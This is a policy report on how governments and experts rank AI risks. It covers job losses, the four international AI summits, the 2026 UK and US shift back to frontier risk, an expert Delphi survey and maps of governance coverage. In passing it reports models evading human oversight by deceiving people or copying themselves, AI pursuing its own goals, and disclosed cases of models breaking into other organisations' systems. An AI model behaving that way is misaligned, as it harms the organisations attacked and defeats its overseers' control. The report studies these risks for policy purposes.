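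Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would put full employment first. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose work. His reason is that workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers compete for them. For the financial risks, Vamvakidis and Wu also recommend familiar tools, such as making banks hold more capital against loans to the AI sector and limiting how much they lend to it.

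Few officials explicitly rank job losses with weapons or cyberattacks. Raman and colleagues come close, listing socioeconomic disruption alongside both as an intolerable risk. In the *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from SCSP, an American think tank concerned with national competitiveness, the task force treats spreading the benefits of AI across the workforce as part of keeping America's lead in the technology. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner help to lead the task force. Its members include Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, who run RAISE US, so the same people can favour retraining and still consider jobs a matter of national strategy.

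The case for a higher ranking depends on whether AI will resemble earlier technologies. Displaced workers recovered in the past largely because new kinds of work appeared that machines could not do. Some economists argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall sharply and permanently. Such a loss would be worse than many of the attacks that governments prepare for. B&FT's *AI and the broken career ladder* (2026), a newspaper commentary, accepts that effects across the economy remain limited but argues that waiting for clear proof would be a mistake. Officials use the same reasoning when they demand safeguards before anyone has built a biological weapon with AI.

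Giving these risks a higher priority would make sense if it led governments to collect better data and prepare for sudden losses. The usual methods of security policy would be less useful. An agency can withhold a model that helps people make pathogens, but withholding one that settles insurance claims would also deprive customers of a faster service. Central banks offer a better example because they treat a financial crash as a threat to the whole country but deal with it through stress tests and capital rules.

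### The same trend as a gain and a loss

Bengio and colleagues write that risks to jobs and gains in productivity "often stem from the same AI applications". Punongbayan cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. At that rate, 87 people can do the work that took 100 (100 ÷ 1.15). If the number of customer queries stays the same, the company can cut 13 jobs. If cheaper service brings in 15% more queries, the company still needs all 100 people, and if the increase is larger, it has to hire.

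A government's risk register could therefore list the spread of this assistant as a threat to employment and its slow uptake as a threat to growth, and both entries could be correct. Slowing adoption would give workers more time to adjust, and Bengio and colleagues list pacing deployment as a possible remedy. But slower adoption would also delay the better service and higher output.

A policy that protects junior office workers by slowing AI adoption could make a market crash more likely. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned of trouble if markets overestimate the returns on AI, if profits arrive late or if the public loses trust. He also credited AI investment with helping the British economy hold up better than expected. Slow adoption would delay profits from AI. Rapid adoption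 would help to justify the investment, but partly by letting companies do the same work with fewer people.

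## What the government AI summits put on the agenda

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and each host has chosen different subjects. The UK held the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. At the fourth, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026, countries mostly discussed how to give more people access to AI. None of the texts agreed at the summits is legally binding. But governments have used the summits to commission research, set deadlines for companies and bring ministers together with the heads of AI laboratories, so a risk on the agenda gets attention that other risks do not.

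### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government, which hosted the summit, narrowed its scope in advance. Its paper *AI Safety Summit* (2023) concentrates on the misuse of AI, such as using a new model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums.

The hosts argued that the most capable models were improving so quickly and unpredictably that countries urgently needed to discuss them. The OECD, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation), the G7 group of rich democracies and other bodies were already working on the wider harms. The hosts wanted a small meeting of about 100 people that would not duplicate this work, and said they did not mean to minimise the risks they had left out.

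This division of labour made some sense. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating the first treaty on AI between governments, covering human rights and democracy. But the summit brought world leaders together with the heads of the leading AI companies, which a treaty negotiation does not do. The choice of subjects also did not follow from the meaning of "AI safety", which the scoping paper defines as preventing and reducing harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. Biased hiring software that denies someone a job would fit that definition.

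More than 100 organisations objected to the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations among the signatories. They complained that the summit focused on remote dangers from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while the people most affected by AI had little say. Their examples of present harm included workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers judged by their postcode. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, added that British public bodies were already making automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

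Some critics also disliked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. That was a fair criticism of the definition four AI companies had adopted in July 2023, which covered only models more capable than any in existence. The UK's definition also included models that matched the best available, so it covered the leading chatbots of the day but left out most hiring software.

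The declaration that countries agreed on the first day was broader than the agenda. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls many issues "critically important", including fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias. It then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries set out a new plan only for these frontier risks, which was to build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop policies to deal with them. For everyday harms, they welcomed existing efforts. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the text along with the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

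Participants disagreed about priorities. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as those from frontier AI, citing election interference, crime and inequality. The boldest proposals mostly concerned advanced models. They included presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and requiring an infallible off-switch for any AI in critical infrastructure. Participants left both ideas for later meetings.

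Bletchley's lasting results also concerned frontier AI more than everyday harm. Countries commissioned the review that became the International AI Safety Report. Ten of them, along with the EU and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, backed a plan for testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not name China among the governments, although China had agreed to the declaration the day before.

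*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, found that the summit had moved long-term risks to the front of the debate, but still judged it a substantive contribution to global governance. The signatories of the open letter were right about which risks got the attention. How much that mattered depends on how well governments handled the other harms elsewhere. The EU, for one, has since postponed the duties it places on suppliers of hiring and credit software.

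### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit and widened the agenda. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* announced talks on innovation and on sharing the benefits of AI equally, as well as on safety.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on May 21 that called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement with a part on each goal. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both texts. In the part on safety, ministers singled out two severe risks: models that help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They did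 not mention cyberattacks, which had been a main concern at Bletchley. In the part on innovation, they supported adopting AI in manufacturing, logistics, finance and public services.

The wider agenda mostly added benefits of AI and left out the subjects that Bletchley's critics had wanted. Neither text mentions bias, discrimination or misinformation by name, although ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". They discussed retraining as a way to make workers confident users of AI and raise productivity, but did not mention possible job losses.

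The most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The companies also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before training where appropriate, and to tell governments about matters too sensitive to publish.

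The signatories included Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, and companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. China's government took part in the summit, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the signatories of the ministers' statement. More organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025, according to the update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

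A company that sets its own threshold can set it high, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them. Governments had intended to help by agreeing on shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said companies would decide when not to release a model and countries would decide when a risk became severe. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France, but the statement agreed there nine months later contained no thresholds.

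### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, and co-chaired it with India. The summit's main text was a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories commit to narrowing digital divides and speeding up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as poverty, health and the environment. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists further priorities, including avoiding market concentration, steering AI's effects on work and making the technology environmentally sustainable.

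The Paris agenda therefore still included risks, but different ones. Energy and the future of work were among the main subjects, although the UK had left mass automation to other forums in 2023. Climate Action reported that the International Energy Agency would launch an observatory to track how much electricity AI uses. The signatories commended the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but they agreed to nothing new on weapons or loss of control.

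The US vice president, JD Vance, objected to the emphasis on safety. He told other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that he put innovation above regulation and international accords.

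*JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes a promise to cut red tape. In the extracts given in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), Vance first promised to keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide", then warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In that warning, the danger comes from the rules, and people stand to lose the technology itself.

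The United States and the UK refused to sign the statement. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two unions, while HCAMag reported 64 signatories in all, including China and the Vatican. The numbers probably differ because some signatories joined later.

The two governments seem to have refused for different reasons. Vance's speech suggests that Washington disliked the prospect of international rules. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Three days after the speech, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

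A presenter on the American broadcaster NPR, introducing a report by Shivaram (2025), said the summit was becoming "less and less about safety". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the security risks of advanced AI. The 2023 open letter had also called Bletchley a missed opportunity, but for almost the opposite reason. The complaint about Paris is fair when applied to frontier threats, but anyone who counts lost jobs, energy use and concentrated markets as safety problems could reply that these got more attention in Paris than at either earlier summit.

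### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the global South, and Fortune (2026) reported that many people hoped it would help to stop the benefits of AI from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras:

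| Pillar | What countries supported | Voluntary project or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI | A charter on spreading AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI | A collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures and technical solutions | A shared set of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
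| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | AI skills and training | Principles for reskilling and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient AI | Principles for efficient systems and a guide to infrastructure |

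The New Delhi Declaration never uses the word "risk", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses it more than a dozen times. The closest passage is in the part on secure and trusted AI, where countries agreed that it was important to understand "potential security aspects" better but named no threat. The declaration also doesn't mention bias, misinformation or job losses, although it recognises AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. Most of its pillars address lack of access, which is close to what the UN's advisory body called missed uses.

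The declaration was easy to sign because it contains so few obligations, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The United States and the UK, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. News reports give different totals because countries kept joining and some reports count only countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Three more countries had raised the total to 91 by February 24, 2026, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's undated list has 92 endorsers, including 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

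Companies made two promises of their own, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised findings about how people use AI, and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages, cultures and local settings. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with Indian companies such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

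Both promises could be useful. Better figures on use would show where adoption is low, and better language tests could expose failures like those of the models that struggled with a Slovenian dialect. But these tests check whether a model serves its users well, which is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Companies had promised in Seoul to hold back a frontier model if they could not make it safe enough. The New Delhi promises were called "frontier" more because of the companies that made them than because of what they covered.

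In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh describes a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Wider participation probably explains part of it. Three African countries took part at Bletchley, while 12 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A government whose citizens mostly don't use AI may reasonably worry more about being left out than about what new models can do. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 must also have mattered, since few hosts would have expected the United States to sign a text about frontier safety after Vance's speech.

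### The UN dialogue and the plans for Geneva

The UN has started a separate process that is open to all its members. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI but includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software and gaps in countries' ability to use AI.

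The dialogue offers a place in the discussion to the 118 countries that took part in none of the earlier initiatives the UN advisory body examined. It is less suited to setting limits on frontier models, because most of the 193 members have no company that builds them, and the members that do have little reason to let the others decide.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in the series in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. Its government had set out the broad outlines by August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The findings on AI use that companies promised in New Delhi are due by the Geneva summit, so delegates should have new evidence on adoption. Neither the New Delhi Declaration nor the company commitments set a similar deadline for work on frontier safety.

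### Do the summits focus on frontier models?

The AI summits moved away from frontier models over time. The hosts at Bletchley deliberately chose them as the subject, while at Seoul frontier safety shared the programme with innovation and inclusivity. People often describe the summits as meetings about frontier models, but that description fits Paris poorly and New Delhi hardly at all.

The wording of the agreed texts changed in the same way. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration and 12 times in the much longer Seoul ministerial statement, though never in that statement's parts on innovation and inclusivity. It does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration.

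Counting words is a crude test that misses one way frontier risk stayed on the agenda. The International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi, described biological, cyber and loss-of-control threats in detail. Delegates at both summits could read it, although their leaders then agreed on texts about other things.

The Bletchley summit also gave some attention to the benefits of AI. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme there to support responsible AI in Africa. Still, a critic in 2023 could fairly have said that the summit focused more on frontier dangers than on people who might miss out on AI. That criticism fits the 2025 and 2026 summits much less well, because the series has since moved most of the way towards the critic's position.

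### Frontier risk returns in London and Washington

Frontier risk returned to politics, mostly outside the summit series, in the months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In late September 2026, following warnings of an extinction-level event, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wanted the country to take a lead in dealing with such threats. A few days later, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between it and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

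In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given at Imperial College London on October 12, Narayan (2026) described Britain as entering "the age of super intelligence". He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them in 1833. Narayan argued that governments need experts as well as laws, and that the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, could supply them.

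The speech addressed frontier threats and everyday harms together. Narayan promised to put public safety first and to legislate wherever necessary, and also talked about jobs, a ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Bletchley's scoping paper had assigned harms like these to other forums.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further before a parliamentary committee on November 30. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

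- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail deals with loss of control and the last partly with misuse, the two categories the UK had chosen for the Bletchley summit three years earlier. The other two guardrails would give developers less say over what outsiders learn about incidents like those of July.

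Burnham was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The prime minister said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham in a letter that the government published the same day. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On December 2, two months after the complaint about doomerism, Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026)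 that Narayan had suggested he was worried about human extinction.

The United States, which had dismissed hand-wringing about safety in Paris, also changed course, though without new legal duties. On September 29, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord's title does not necessarily signal a focus on the most powerful systems.

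Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

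Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The trade unions and human rights groups that wrote to Sunak in 2023 had voiced the same suspicion about Bletchley.

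## Which risks experts rank highest and which ones rules cover

Summit hosts choose their subjects partly for diplomatic reasons, so an agenda is a poor guide to which risks matter most. Some researchers have instead polled experts, while others have counted how often laws, official reports and newspapers cover each risk. The two methods give quite different results. The concentration of power in a few hands, for example, ranks much higher among experts' concerns than among the risks that AI rules cover.

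### How the Delphi study worked

The most detailed ranking comes from Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the group.

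The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, none of which covers benefits missed by not using AI. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

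| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
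| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

An expert who gave a risk 20 points for minor harm, 50 for substantial, 20 for severe and 10 for catastrophic would predict an average severity of 3.2 and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

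### What the experts expected

Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
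| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that wealth and influence become concentrated among the owners of powerful AI. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", as in the MIT repository.

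Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order by severity means very little. The chance of catastrophe distinguishes them better. Experts gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe. They gave false information a lower chance, but it still made the top five. They seem to have expected that false information would probably do moderate harm, while AI systems pursuing their own goals would do either little harm or a great deal.

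Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These figures can't be added up to show that a catastrophe is almost certain, because one disaster could count under several risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. The chance was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The largest falls were mostly among the risks that started highest. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or the falls may have been larger only because the starting figures were higher.

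Three of the five persistent risks are social and economic. In their written comments, experts argued that job losses would deepen existing inequalities, that large models would keep consuming energy, and that the firms developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. A developer's safety team can do little about these problems. Saeri and colleagues assign them to governments, to be handled through competition policy, labour protections and other measures.

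Experts in the study judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and companies that supply computing power and data the least. They thought the most exposed sectors were information, finance and national security. They gave most of the responsibility for acting on the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### How far to trust the percentages

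The severity scale requires comparisons that nobody knows how to make. Taken literally, its top level equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. One level down, an authoritarian takeover counts the same as a loss of $100 million. Two experts could both give a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe while one imagined mass death and the other an expensive failure of computer networks. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers created this gap after a trial run, when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year.

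The 10% line is no more reliable. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call it a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. This matters most for the mitigation scenario, where all five remaining risks are within two percentage points of the line. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, but the frameworks they cite deal with dams, whose engineers have records of past failures. The Delphi figures summarise what people believe, so the footnote is a better guide to interpreting them than the paper's call for action.

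"Pragmatic mitigations" is also vague. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they feared a specific budget would anchor the answers, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system.

The panel probably leaned towards worry. It included volunteers, and only 20% of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's.

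The ranking is also less reliable than it looks because a different group of specialists rated each risk. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study privacy, weapons could rank higher for that reason alone. The smallest group, 34 people, rated environmental harm.

One question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by severity. Weapons and power centralisation rank high by both methods, so they are the most secure results in the study. But no risk was chosen by more than about a quarter of the panel, so the experts were far from agreeing on what to tackle first.

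### The UN poll of May 2024

An earlier poll, commissioned by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, produced a very different list. It surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries between May 13 and 25, 2024, asking how concerned they were, in each of 14 areas, that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months.

The largest share of experts, 78%, were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation and impersonation. States' use of AI in armed conflict followed at 75%, then inequality arising from who owns and controls the technology at 74%, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups at 72%. About 42% were concerned or very concerned about AI systems taking unintended autonomous actions. Only unintended interactions between AI systems concerned fewer experts.

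The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that experts moved on from worrying about fake news in 2024 to worrying about dangerous machines by the end of 2025. The UN poll measured concern that a harm would grow within 18 months, whereas the Delphi study measured how bad it might get within five years. Someone could be certain that fake videos will multiply but doubt that they will kill a million people, and also think a runaway AI system unlikely before 2026 but disastrous if it came later.

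The Delphi study and the UN poll also categorise risks differently. The study's "dangerous capabilities" category includes people misusing a model, which the poll counted separately. The study's closest match to the poll's "unintended autonomous actions" is AI that pursues its own goals, which was not in the study's top five risks by severity.

The two groups of experts also differed in makeup. About half of those in the UN poll were nationals of countries outside the UN's Western group, and 67 were from Africa, while only two Delphi experts gave Africa as their region. Such differences affect the results. In the UN poll, respondents from outside the Western group were noticeably more worried about unintended autonomous actions, and women were more worried than men in all 14 areas, with some of the widest gaps on human rights and discrimination. The Delphi panel was 68% male. To detect a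 real trend, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions every year, which Saeri and colleagues suggest as a next step.

Because the polls are so different, their agreement is more informative than their disagreement. Both groups ranked weapons, malicious use, and the concentration of wealth and power near the top.

### What the rules cover

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to find out which of the same 24 risks appear in documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts on AI. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in October 2025, and CSET announced an expanded version covering more than 1,000 documents in April 2026.

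The team used a language model to rate how well each of the more than 950 documents in the archive covers each risk, because people would have needed a very long time to read them all closely. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models' ratings with those of six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for an archive of that size. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, which presents the current results, describes a full validation study as still under way.

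According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these risks had the most and the least coverage:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the security of AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
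| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

None of the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe is among the five most covered. Five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10% even with mitigations. Two of them, power centralisation and environmental harm, are among the least covered. The other three, including weapons and cyberattacks, fall between the most and least covered.

In the pilot, the documents dealt most with the public administration, scientific research and national security sectors. The Delphi experts also considered national security highly exposed, but they rated information and finance as more exposed than public administration or scientific research.

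Most of the documents in the map are in English and come from the US federal government, and many are proposals that may never become law. A simple count gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as the EU's AI Act, although readers can filter the online charts for texts in force. The language model also tends to find coverage that isn't there when a text uses governance terms. This probably inflates the score for "governance failure", because nearly every law about AI mentions oversight and regulation, whether or not it addresses the risk that they will fail.

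A low score can also mislead, because AGORA collects only texts that address AI directly and so leaves out general competition and environmental laws. Blocking a merger between two AI companies may do more to limit the concentration of power than a dozen AI bills that mention it, but the map would not include that decision. Readers can fairly conclude that American AI policy contains little about power centralisation, but other laws may still apply to it.

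### State reports and newspapers

American states are a useful second test, because their officials have explained their thinking at length. By the time of a study by Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Regulating AI*, 31 states had set up committees to examine AI and 18 of these had published reports. The researchers compared the risks in those 18 reports with the 65 documents then in the MIT repository, which they treated as a sample of the research literature:

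| Risk | Share of research literature | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 16% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

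State officials and researchers paid similar attention to discrimination and jobs. They parted on the most extreme dangers: nearly half of the research documents discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals, and not one state report did. (For weapons and cyberattacks, the text of the paper gives 13% instead of 16%, but only the higher figure fits three reports out of 18.)

The gap on power centralisation looks large but is weaker evidence. It too rests on three of the 18 reports, and it missed the lenient statistical cutoff the researchers used to identify differences. It does point in the same direction as the MIT and CSET map.

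The comparison is also lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The documents in the repository exist to list risks, so they name more of them than reports by committees that are also thinking about schools, hospitals and economic growth. But the committees did lean towards the benefits. The researchers scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, and benefits scored higher overall. In government services, for instance, benefits scored 83% of the maximum and risks 58%, while in agriculture no report mentioned any risks.

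Newspapers have yet another set of priorities. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles on AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several:

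- **Societal risks:** 50.6% of articles, mostly about economic harm or about deception, especially in politics
- **Legal and rights-related risks:** 32.9%, chiefly privacy and discrimination
- **Cognitive risks:** 14.2%, including overreliance and damage to mental health
- **Content safety risks:** 8.3%, such as child abuse material and instructions for weapons
- **Existential risks:** 7.2%, including loss of control
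- **Environmental risks:** 1.9%

Existential risk was therefore a small part of the bad news about AI, which gives a little more reason to doubt that it crowded out coverage of other harms. The order was nearly the same across regions but varied with politics. Right-leaning outlets wrote more often than left-leaning ones about existential risks (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and less often about environmental ones (0.7% against 2.4%).

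The study can't show how much the press wrote about the concentration of power, because the researchers dropped that category when the model was bad at recognising it. The model was also far from perfect on the other categories, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had found. The large gaps, such as the one between societal and environmental risks, should hold despite these problems, but small ones may not.

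### Why experts and rules differ

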